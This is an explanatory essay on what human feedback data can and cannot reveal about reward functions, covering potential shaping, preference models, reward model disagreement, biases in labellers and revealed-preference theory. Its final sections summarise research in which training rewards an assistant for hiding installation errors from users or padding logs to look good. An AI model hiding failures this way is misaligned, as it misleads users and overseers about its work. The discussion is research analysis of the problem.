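Skalse and colleagues group together all the reward functions that would produce the same data. Write $f(R)$ for the data that a reward function $R$ would produce, and $g(R)$ for whatever the developer wants to work out from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity in the data is harmless for that purpose if, for every two reward functions,

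$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2).$$

Chambers and Echenique's efficiency test relies on the same reasoning, since a planner can reject an allocation that fails the test without knowing which utility profile is right.

The test depends on the purpose as much as on the data. Suppose the developer knows only that A is the best reply, and these two reward functions both fit:

| | A | B | C |
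|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | 10 | 9 | −100 |
| $R_2$ | 10 | −100 | 9 |

An assistant that always gives A earns 10 under either function, but one that gives A nine times in ten and B otherwise earns 9.9 on average under $R_1$ and −1 under $R_2$. The second case is realistic because training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model leaves some probability on every reply that model could give. Skalse and colleagues also point out that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find the best policy, and suggest that developers may therefore want data that determine the ranking of all policies, not only the best one.

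### Rewards over several steps

Skalse and colleagues study systems that take a series of actions, such as an agent that books a trip. Each action moves the system from one state to another and earns a reward. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight, so a reward two steps after the first is multiplied by $\gamma^2$. The return of an episode is the sum of its discounted rewards.

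In this setting, very different reward functions can agree about every policy. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, with a potential of zero for states that end the episode. Then replace the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$ by

$$r'(s, s') = r(s, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Skalse and colleagues credit this transformation, called potential shaping, to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, who proved that it never changes which policies are optimal.

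Suppose an assistant can either ask a clarifying question and then answer, or write a draft and then revise it. The discount factor is 0.9, and the potential is 2 at the start, 10 after the question, and 0 after the draft. The new reward for asking the question is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 6.

| Rewards | Plan | First step | Second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ask, then answer | −1 | 10 | 8.0 |
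| Original | Draft, then revise | 3 | 4 | 6.6 |
| Shaped | Ask, then answer | 6 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Shaped | Draft, then revise | 1 | 4 | 4.6 |

Asking first is better by 1.4 both before and after shaping, even though shaping changes every reward but one. Shaping adds an amount for arriving in a state and subtracts the same amount for leaving it, so only the starting potential remains, and it lowers both returns by 2. It also lowers the return of any policy that mixes the two plans by 2, so shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, not only the best one.

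The unknown constant on each prompt is the one-step case of potential shaping. When a reply ends the episode, shaping only subtracts the prompt's potential from the reward of every reply. Over several steps, shaping also needs a matching term for the next state, so an arbitrary constant for each state does not amount to shaping. Rawat's recovered engine rewards lack that term, so they could mislead someone who used them to plan ahead.

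### What different comparisons leave open

In the example, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that a person comparing the two whole plans would choose asking first about 80% of the time under both the original and the shaped rewards, so their choices would not distinguish the two. If people instead compared only the first steps and judged each by its own reward, they would choose the draft 98% of the time under the original rewards and the question 99% of the time under the shaped ones.

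Skalse and colleagues work out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data of each of several kinds. For noisy comparisons, they assume that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, applied to returns rather than rewards, with a known noise level.

| Data | What stays open | Enough to find an optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of stretches of any length | Rewards for steps that cannot happen | Yes |
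| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal starting potentials, and rewards for steps the system cannot reach | Yes |
| Choices between gambles over whole episodes | The same, plus the scale of the rewards | Yes |
| Comparisons without noise | At least the scale, and often much more | Not always |

The last column applies only if the developer uses the reward in the environment where people gave the feedback. Under that condition, there is a strong case that ambiguity about the reward function is often harmless. For example, noisy comparisons of whole episodes can never single out one reward function, but all the functions that fit them have the same optimal policies.

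People who make mistakes can reveal more than people who never do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a system can take a safe action worth 0 or a risky one that wins or loses with equal probability. Losing is worth −10, so the risky action is better on average if winning is worth 11 and worse if winning is worth 9. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes and never errs ranks winning above the safe outcome, and the safe outcome above losing. Her labels are the same however many she gives, so they can't show which action is better.

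Now suppose that people err, and that ten units of reward in this example equal one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale.

| | Winning beats safe | Safe beats losing | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning is worth 11 | 75% | 73% | Risky |
| Winning is worth 9 | 71% | 73% | Safe |

The risky action is better exactly when people choose winning over the safe outcome more often than they choose the safe outcome over losing. This rule works for any noise, logistic or not, that has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, as long as larger utility gaps mean fewer mistakes. It fails if people judge one of the pairs less accurately than the other.

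The mistakes also have to be common enough to appear in the data. If one unit of reward equalled one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, people would choose the safe outcome over winning about once in 60,000 comparisons when winning is worth 11, and about once in 8,100 when it is worth 9. A developer with a few thousand labels would probably see no mistakes in either case. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on unlimited data and on the exact form of the noise.

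A choice between gambles provides the same information without relying on mistakes. A person who never errs, when offered the safe outcome or an even chance of winning or losing, takes the gamble if winning is worth 11 and refuses it if winning is worth 9.

### Comparisons that fail to identify the best behaviour

Knox and colleagues test the standard model of comparisons, which assumes that people judge a stretch of behaviour by the sum of its rewards. They find three situations in which even unlimited comparisons of this kind may not identify an optimal policy.

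The remaining ambiguity can change what a trained system does even when no outcome depends on chance. Suppose a system can end a task with one bad step worth −10 or take two milder steps to end it properly. If each milder step is worth −4, the longer route is better because it totals −8. If each is worth −6, the longer route totals −12 and the shorter one is better. Someone who compares single steps without error ranks a milder step above the bad one in both cases, so her labels don't show which route is better. Her comparison of the complete routes would.

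Another failure occurs when episodes can have different lengths, and noise doesn't prevent it. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step it takes before reaching a goal. The best policy is to go there directly. If we add two points to every step, the robot gains a point for each step and does best by never arriving. But people usually compare stretches of equal length. If both stretches are five steps long, the change adds ten points to each, so the predicted labels stay the same. In grid-world experiments with both simulated and human labels, Knox and colleagues found that learning with the standard model performed catastrophically in such tasks unless they corrected for this problem.

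This result is consistent with the first row of the table, where noisy comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. Skalse and colleagues let people compare stretches of different lengths, including an empty one, and comparing one step with no step shows whether the step is worth more or less than nothing. Developers can also avoid the problem by giving every episode the same length, which Knox and colleagues describe as common practice. The constant is harmless for an assistant that gives one reply and stops, but it could determine whether an agent that decides when its task is finished stops promptly or carries on indefinitely.

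The remaining failure concerns the discount factor. Suppose an agent can earn 5 now or 8 one step later. Waiting is worth 7.2 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the agent should wait, but only 4 with a factor of 0.5, so it should take the 5. Comparisons of single steps can reveal the rewards of 5 and 8, but not how much a delay matters. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human feedback for language models rely on such comparisons, with each reply as one step. Skalse and colleagues assume that the developer already knows the discount factor. The factor makes no difference if the reply ends the interaction, but a developer who uses the same reward to plan a long conversation has to get the factor from another source.

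Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a stretch of behaviour were, whatever rewards followed. They measure this with regret, the amount by which the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher reward so far, because the scrape lowers the second car's reward, but most people would presumably prefer the second car's driving.

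If people compare by regret, unlimited comparisons always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies, even without noise and without knowledge of the discount factor. In the gamble example, a person who judges decisions ranks the risky action above the safe one when winning is worth 11 and below it when winning is worth 9, whatever outcome she saw. A single label therefore shows which action is better.

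The developer has to know whether people are judging the result or the decision. Suppose a person prefers a winning gamble to the safe outcome because she likes the result. A developer who reads this label as a judgement of the decision will conclude that the gamble was wise. Knox and colleagues recruited people online to compare stretches of a delivery game, and found that regret predicted their answers better than summed rewards did. The regret model also led to better policies. However, it assumes that people can recognise a good decision, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with less expertise.

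### Using the reward in a new environment

Developers often train a system in one environment and use it in another. A robot, for example, may learn in a simulator before it works in a building. Ambiguity that was harmless in the first environment can then become serious.

Suppose a self-driving taxi learns its reward function from an expert driver, who always takes a shortcut. In the training city, the shortcut leads to an early arrival half the time and to a traffic jam half the time. The main road is always worth 1. Two reward functions explain the expert's choice equally well:

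| | Early arrival | Traffic jam | Shortcut in the training city | Shortcut in the new city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 10 | −4 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Alternative | −4 | 10 | 3 | −2.6 |

In the new city, the shortcut leads to an early arrival 90% of the time. This makes it an even better choice under the true reward, but a taxi that has learned the alternative reward will avoid it. We could also give the shortcut any learned value in the new city while keeping its average in the training city at 3. For example, a reward of −125.75 for an early arrival and 131.75 for a jam would make its value in the new city −100.

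Skalse and colleagues prove this for environments with any number of states and actions. If an action has different outcome probabilities in the new environment, then for any number one picks, some reward function fits the training data and gives the action that number as its average reward in the new environment. The theorem holds even if the developer knows the exact long-run value of every action in the training environment. It therefore also holds if the developer has only data that could be calculated from those values, including the behaviour of an expert who always acts optimally or who makes mistakes of certain standard kinds.

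The theorem requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome and not only on the action. It also doesn't cover comparisons in which people see the outcomes. One comparison between an early arrival and a traffic jam would rule out the alternative reward. Under Skalse and colleagues' assumptions, noisy comparisons of stretches of any length determine the reward of every step possible in training, and those rewards remain correct when the probabilities change.

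However, comparisons provide no information about steps that were impossible in training. Suppose a developer trains a travel assistant on comparisons of suggested itineraries, and later connects it to a booking system that charges the user's card. None of the training comparisons involved a charge. Skalse and colleagues note that when the reachable states in the new environment are very different, the learned reward depends mostly on how the learning algorithm tends to generalise. Reward models that were equally accurate on itineraries may then assign very different rewards to the same charge.

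### Separating the causes of disagreement

The theorems concern reward functions that fit unlimited data. Real reward models can also disagree for other reasons. Suppose two of them, trained on the same labels, rank replies B and C in opposite orders. If no label bears on how B compares with C, the disagreement comes from non-identification, and more labels of the same kind won't help. If the labels include twenty noisy comparisons of B with C, the problem is a shortage of data, and a few thousand more comparisons would probably settle the order. If the existing labels already support one order but training stopped before both models had learned it, longer training would help.

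Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured disagreement among ten reward models trained on the same preferences. They started with a small version of Gemma, an open model from Google, and trained it to predict about 50,000 preference pairs. They then froze the network and trained ten output layers on top of it, one for each reward model, which each turned the same 2,048 internal numbers into a score. On four sets of benchmark questions, the variance of the ten scores for a reply ranged from 3 to 14, or a standard deviation of about 1.7 to 3.7 points.

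Reward models can give different scores without changing what the trained system does. The next table shows four hypothetical reward models. Its last column gives the factor by which training with a penalty of strength 1 would multiply the odds of A against B.

| Model | Score of A | Score of B | Higher-scoring reply | Change in the odds of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 1 | A | × 2.7 |
| X | 7 | 6 | A | × 2.7 |
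| Y | 4 | 2 | A | × 7.4 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | B | × 0.37 |

W and X give very different scores but produce the same policy. Y ranks the replies in the same order as W but pushes the policy harder towards A. The developer could undo this difference by doubling the penalty, provided that Y doubles all the gaps between W's scores. Only Z changes which reply training favours.

Banerjee and colleagues also measured the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected replies. The gaps varied substantially across the ten models, so the models don't differ only by a constant, as W and X do. But the gaps would also vary if some models' scores were only stretched versions of others', as with Y. Neither measurement shows how often two models ranked the same pair of replies in opposite orders.

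The experiment's design suggests that much of this disagreement has causes other than non-identification. With the network frozen, finding the best output layer is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. If the pairs differ in every combination of the 2,048 numbers, and no scoring rule fits all the labels perfectly, there is a single best set of weights for the gaps between scores. With enough training, all ten layers would reach it. The layers were trained on the same pairs, but with only one pass through half of the dataset. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the disagreement to limited data and randomness in the optimisation.

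Errors in estimating the reward can change what a trained system does even if the data identify the reward. In a simulation with three possible replies and known true rewards, Banerjee and colleagues added random errors to the rewards 1,000 times and optimised a policy for each set of estimates. Of these policies, 39% did worse than choosing a reply at random. That share depends on the size of the errors they chose, and training can take uncertainty about the rewards into account.

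Reward models can also reverse their rankings for reasons that have little to do with what people want. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes reversals after rewordings that keep the meaning, though its method searches for rewordings that cause reversals.

Even a reversed ranking is harmless if the replies are equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. A reward model can score "red" above "green" without penalty, but every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones.

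### What the base model contributes

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. This base model affects how the reward model scores replies unlike any in the preference data. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models built on Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score of every possible one-word answer.

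The researchers used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern a person's own goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The ten answers that the Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

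These ten reward models also differed in their training data, so Christian and colleagues trained their own, using the same preferences and settings for both base models. The difference appeared again. It was widest at the start of training, then narrowed and levelled off about a third of the way through. The base models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave these words, even before they were trained to follow instructions.

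More preference data reduced the difference. In these experiments, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the gap between Llama and Gemma, and a gap still remained between both of them and reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Christian and colleagues also found a large gap between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its tendencies too.

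The gap shrinks with more data, so a shortage of data must explain part of it. The rest is harder to explain. The preference datasets consist mostly of ordinary requests, and if they contain nothing that bears on whether love is greater than freedom, no amount of similar data would settle the question. The preference would then be unidentified, and the base model would in effect supply it. But Christian and colleagues also used a training method that adjusts only a small set of added weights, which may have kept the reward models closer to their starting points than the labels required. One could separate these explanations by adding comparisons directly about such values and checking whether the gap closes.

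The base model also affects a reward model's accuracy on questions that have right answers. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 base models on the same preference data. Replacing the usual Llama model with the best alternative of similar size improved benchmark scores by 3% to 14%. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters were better at judging mathematics than some built on Llama models ten times as large.

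When two reward models disagree about a calculation, the developer can check the answer and keep the better model. But a benchmark can't show whether the principal would call love or freedom the greatest thing ever, because people have different answers. A developer who chooses a base model for its accuracy therefore also chooses its tendencies on questions that the preference data may not settle.

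### Whether the differences reach the assistant

Malik and colleagues tested how much the choice of reward model matters in two common uses. In the first, an assistant writes 16 replies to a question and returns the one the reward model scores highest. Across 113 reward models, benchmark accuracy correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the returned replies. The reward model's errors affect the result directly here, because the user gets whichever reply it scores highest.

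The other use was reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same starting assistant with 17 different reward models and tested the results on nine sets of tasks. Very poor reward models produced worse assistants, but reward models across a wide range of benchmark scores, from 49.8 to 68.5, produced assistants that performed about equally well. This is some of the best practical evidence that differences between reward models are often harmless. Part of the reason may be that training penalizes moving away from the starting model, which limits how far any reward model can change the assistant.

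The exceptions were reward models that didn't match the assistant. Assistants performed significantly worse when the reward model came from a different line of base models, or had learned from different prompts than the assistant trained on. Some of these reward models were among the most accurate on the benchmark. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues retrained these assistants with a weaker penalty. A developer therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a reward model's remaining errors will matter, because this also depends on which replies the assistant tends to produce during training.

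Assistants that perform equally well on nine sets of tasks can also behave differently. Two assistants can solve the same number of mathematics problems and still give different advice to someone deciding whether to leave a secure job or move closer to family. Christian and colleagues' results suggest that such advice could depend on which base model the reward model was built on, but the evidence comes from scores of single words and short phrases. One could test this by training two copies of an assistant, using reward models built on different base models, and comparing their advice.

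## When people giving feedback make mistakes or have no settled preference

Most of the results so far assume that people choose what they prefer, apart from random slips. But many mistakes are not random. Suppose nine in ten labellers choose the reassuring reply about the mole over the one urging a visit to the doctor, because the reassuring reply sounds more confident. The Bradley-Terry model would estimate that reply's reward as 2.2 higher than the other's. More labels of the same kind would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

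A developer could correct for the labellers' attraction to confident prose, but only after deciding that it is a mistake and not a taste.

### Separating what people want from how they choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two things that nobody observes. One is a reward function $R$, which describes what a person wants. The other is a planner $p$, a decision procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her biases and limitations. Write $\pi$ for her policy, which is what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour when

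$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, so watching her for longer can't help. Every reward function $R$ still fits, because it can be paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ regardless of $R$. The table gives five explanations for why someone picks the reassuring reply.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | Best reply for her |
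|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Aims at her health but trusts confident prose too much | High for replies that protect her health | See a doctor |
| Indifferent | Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Either |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Reassurance |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | See a doctor |
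| Reversed | The sensible planner, made to pursue the opposite of any reward | The sensible reward function with its sign changed | Reassurance |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. The indifferent pair implies that the labeler wants nothing, the greedy pair that she never makes a mistake, and the anti-greedy pair that everything she does is a mistake. A developer who only wanted to predict her labels could use any of the five explanations, but one building an assistant to choose better than she does needs to know which is right.

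The potential loss is large. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, here the shortfall from the best policy for the true reward function, and apply a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues that holds for any policy $\rho$ the assistant might follow:

$$\max_{R}\, \text{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\rho',\, R}\, \text{Reg}(\rho', R).$$

Whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its regret at least half the worst possible. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the assistant must give one of two replies. The worst possible regret is 2, when it gives a reply worth −1 and the other was worth 1. An assistant that always gives the same reply risks this. Choosing by coin toss cuts the worst-case average regret to 1, and no policy does better. Since every reward function fits the person's behaviour, the observer can't rule out the worst case.

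### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is not simpler than its rivals. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

The argument begins with the degenerate pairs. A program for any pair that fits also gives the person's behaviour, because applying the planner to the reward function produces it. A few extra lines then turn the behaviour into a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, for example, the reward function only has to check whether an action is the one she takes. If the simplest pair that fits needs a million bits and the extra lines need 200, each degenerate pair needs at most 1,000,200 bits. Changing the sign of both parts also takes little extra code, so the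 sensible pair and its reversal have nearly the same length.

The rest of the argument is that the sensible pair is much longer than this, because it has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The sensible pair would have to specify why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that much of this information isn't in the behaviour, because people disagree about which choices are rational, and the same person may change her mind. They also point out that nobody has found a simple method for dividing behaviour into wants and biases, despite long efforts. They present this part of the argument as a conjecture with mostly qualitative support.

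The conclusion about degenerate pairs depends on that conjecture. The usual way of turning simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability for each additional bit. If the sensible pair were the simplest, 200 extra bits would make a degenerate pair vastly less probable, even though the two lengths look almost equal. The sensible pair could be the simplest despite being complicated, because human behaviour is complicated too. If people pursue goals by a flawed procedure, the shortest program for their behaviour might describe those goals and flaws. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that program and add something to it. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt that brains divide neatly into goals and a procedure for pursuing them, but they don't rule it out.

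Simplicity is less help in ruling out the reversed pair, because which pair is simpler may depend on the programming language. The sensible pair might be ten bits shorter, and so about a thousand times as probable, in a language built around rewards and maximising, but the reversed pair might be shorter in one built around costs and minimising.

The argument depends on the choice of language. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim is false in some languages, such as one in which the sensible pair is written as a single "0" and all other pairs are extremely long. They therefore restrict it to languages in which basic steps, such as changing a sign, take little code. A defender of simplicity could reject this restriction, but would then need a reason to use a language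 that favours sensible explanations. Choosing the language because its results seem sensible would bring back the human judgement that simplicity was meant to replace.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann show that also counting a program's running time doesn't rule out the degenerate pairs, though their result for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs needs a further assumption. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs. But combining the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in the others could still meet that requirement, because it splits the complexity between the planner and the reward function.

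### How much a developer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann think it may still be possible to infer preferences. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number would be enough.

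In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to call, which ends the betting and compares their hands. Her cards are strong, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have concluded from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These two reward functions are opposites. An observer who assumes that Alice acts sensibly on her beliefs can tell them apart by seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Without that assumption, her behaviour when she knows his cards would have just as many explanations.

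*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, developers label a few examples, such as "anchoring is a bias", and the system generalises from them. It can then learn from everything people have written about one another's motives. In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring, for instance, may resemble a taste more than other biases. The system would then misclassify cases beyond its examples, and greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories are not well defined. Today's language models readily identify textbook biases, which fits the optimistic scenario, but cases that people themselves would find difficult to classify are a harder test.

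Economists have tried assuming that people make the smallest errors consistent with their choices. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, points out that a mistake looks the same in the data as a passing taste. If errors can be any size, every utility function fits the choices, so the data put no limits on how much people value anything. Banzhaf studied a survey in which residents of the Southern Appalachians chose between ways of restoring ecosystems damaged by acid rain. Under the smallest possible errors and some mild conditions on utility, the average household would pay between $44 and $210 for a given set of improvements. The method needed no errors to explain 97% of the observations.

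Consistent choices can still be mistakes. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a person who always acts to minimise her own happiness. Her choices are consistent, so a utility function fits them without any errors, but it ranks her options in the reverse order of how happy they make her. A utility function would also fit the choices of labellers who always favour confident prose, even if other answers served them better.

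An observer who makes a specific assumption about people's mistakes may still be unable to determine their preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) covers people who plan to wait for a large reward but take a smaller one when it comes close. An observer can't identify the best policy for them from their behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to act well. If an observer assumes only that their average regret shrinks towards zero, their behaviour shows which action they prefer in each situation, but generally not how they rank the other actions.

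### Ranking only what people choose consistently

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank options without trying to separate wants from mistakes in this way. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, and they write this relation as $P^*$. It takes account of her choices from every menu and under every ancillary condition. By "ancillary condition" they mean a feature of the situation, such as the order of the options or which one is the default, that may affect her choice but that a planner would not count as part of the outcome.

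Suppose Jill compares replies A, B and C on a website that can show or hide the name of the model that wrote each one, and can run a timer. The replies stay the same. Under each condition, she consistently picks the available reply that is highest in a fixed ranking.

| Conditions included | Her ranking in the newly added condition | Pairs that $P^*$ ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | A, B, C | A over B, A over C, B over C |
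| Also: names shown | B, A, C | A over C, B over C |
| Also: names shown, timer running | B, C, A | B over C |

Including more conditions can only remove rankings, whereas additional purchases in the earlier shopping example could only add them. Chambers and Echenique assume that one preference lies behind all of a shopper's choices, so each purchase gives more information about it. Bernheim and Rangel don't assume this, so they treat conflicting choices as ambiguous. They show that when each condition has its own utility function, and every menu can occur in every condition, $P^*$ is the same as Pareto domination among "selves", one for each condition. Jill is then like three people who agree only that B is better than C.

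The relation never forms a cycle, however erratic her choices are. If A were above B, B above C, and C above A, she could choose none of them from a menu of all three, because each has a better reply available. But she has to choose something. This proof relies on her choice from all three replies, and AI training data often contain only pairs, so a person can pick A over B, B over C, and C over A and leave a cycle. If she then picks A from all three, the cycle disappears, because she has now chosen A when C was available. A stays above B and B above C, but A and C are unranked.

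Bernheim and Rangel also prove that $P^*$ makes more comparisons than any other relation that never ranks an available option above one the person was willing to choose.

A developer would find it hard to apply this definition directly to labels. A limited set of labels can't show that Jill would *never* choose y over x, and a single slip removes a ranking permanently. If she has a 1% chance of clicking the wrong reply in each comparison, the chance that a correct ranking remains after 500 comparisons of the same pair is less than 1%. The developer would therefore have to distinguish slips from real conflicts, which requires an assumption about noise.

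The relation may also rank very few of the options. Bernheim and Rangel accept this, and suggest excluding choices in which the person misunderstood her options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, even though they know that traffic comes from the right. Evidence about attention or memory can identify such cases. Asking the person which of her choices should count does not neutrally resolve conflicts between them, because her answer is another choice and may conflict with the rest.

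Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, object that choices alone can't tell us which conditions are ancillary. Suppose Jill decides in the evening to go running the next morning, but in the morning she prefers to stay in bed. One could trust the evening decision because she made it away from temptation, or the morning one because she could feel how tired she was. Bernheim and Rangel agree that choices can't settle this, and their framework lets an analyst keep both decisions and leave the options unranked. Anyone who wants a fuller ranking has to judge what is good for Jill.

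In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) discusses a different objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who argues that behavioural welfare economists implicitly assume an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts them. Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel against this charge. If a cafeteria customer never takes liquorice, wherever it is placed, an economist can respect that without assuming that she has a consistent ranking of all snacks. If her choice between chocolate and bananas depends on their position, the economist can leave those two unranked. Bernheim later wrote in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* that he no longer fully agreed with all of his earlier positions.

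But consistent choices can be bad for the person who makes them. If she picks the reassuring reply about her mole under every condition, $P^*$ ranks that reply higher. An analyst could exclude those choices by showing that she misunderstood the replies, but this requires evidence from outside the labels.

### Judging work that people can't fully see

People who rate AI systems often misjudge their options because they don't see everything the system did. An assistant may search the web or run commands in the background and show the user only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such raters as forming beliefs about what they can't see and choosing, with some noise, whatever seems best given those beliefs.

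In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The illustrative numbers below assume that a user who sees a blank log thinks there is an 80% chance that the assistant left the system alone and a 20% chance that it hid a failure.

| What happened | What the user sees | True value | Value to the user, given her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant left the system alone | Blank log | 0 | −1 |
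| The installation failed and the error appeared | Error message | −4 | −4 |
| The installation failed and the assistant hid the error | Blank log | −5 | −1 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user would prefer the visible error to the hidden one 73% of the time if she could see everything. Because she can't, she prefers the blank log 95% of the time. Standard training then gives hidden failures a value of −1, so it rewards the assistant for hiding errors.

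Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy makes people overestimate its results more than they would overestimate the best policy's. Their definition doesn't require the assistant to intend to deceive. They also describe overjustification, in which the assistant accepts a worse actual result in order to look good, for example by producing long logs to prove it did the work. They prove that when any given outcome always looks the same to the rater, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these problems.

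A developer who knew the user's beliefs could take them into account when interpreting her labels, but this might not be enough. Write $u$ for the value of leaving the system alone and $h$ for the value of a hidden failure, with a visible error fixed at −4. Comparisons of blank logs with error messages then reveal only that

$$0.8u + 0.2h = -1.$$

The true values of 0 and −5 satisfy this equation, but so do $u = -2$ and $h = 3$, which would make hiding errors good. No number of labels of this kind can distinguish the two pairs. A second kind of blank log could help, such as one that appears unusually quickly and that she believes is equally likely to mean either outcome. Its value would be −2.5 under the true pair and 0.5 under the other. Lang and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity disappears in some cases and in others is large enough to allow arbitrarily high regret.

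These calculations also require the developer to know what raters believe. If a rater reasoned perfectly and understood exactly how the assistant behaves, her feedback would be right on average even when she saw nothing. Real raters lack this knowledge, especially when training keeps changing the assistant.

### Answers without a settled preference

In the cases so far, raters had a definite preference, even if their labels didn't show it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings of AI outputs don't reflect a stable preference. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but gave an answer anyway.

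Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of AI replies. They found 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange more than once and gave scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. When an AI answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one person gave the reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified this as a non-attitude, a response with no preference behind it. Another person scored a neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 and 54. The researchers classified this as a constructed preference, formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. She may have seen the answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other.

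The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement of which exchanges give people something to have a preference about.

PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are, provides a better measure of how often wording matters. In 281 comparisons of prompts with the same meaning, people's scores for the two prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and a score of 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. Under Bernheim and Rangel's definition, an analyst who treated wording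 as an ancillary condition would count these scores as conflicting. But the two requests are equally dangerous, so it is more plausible that the person misunderstood one of them than that they were ambivalent about the harm.

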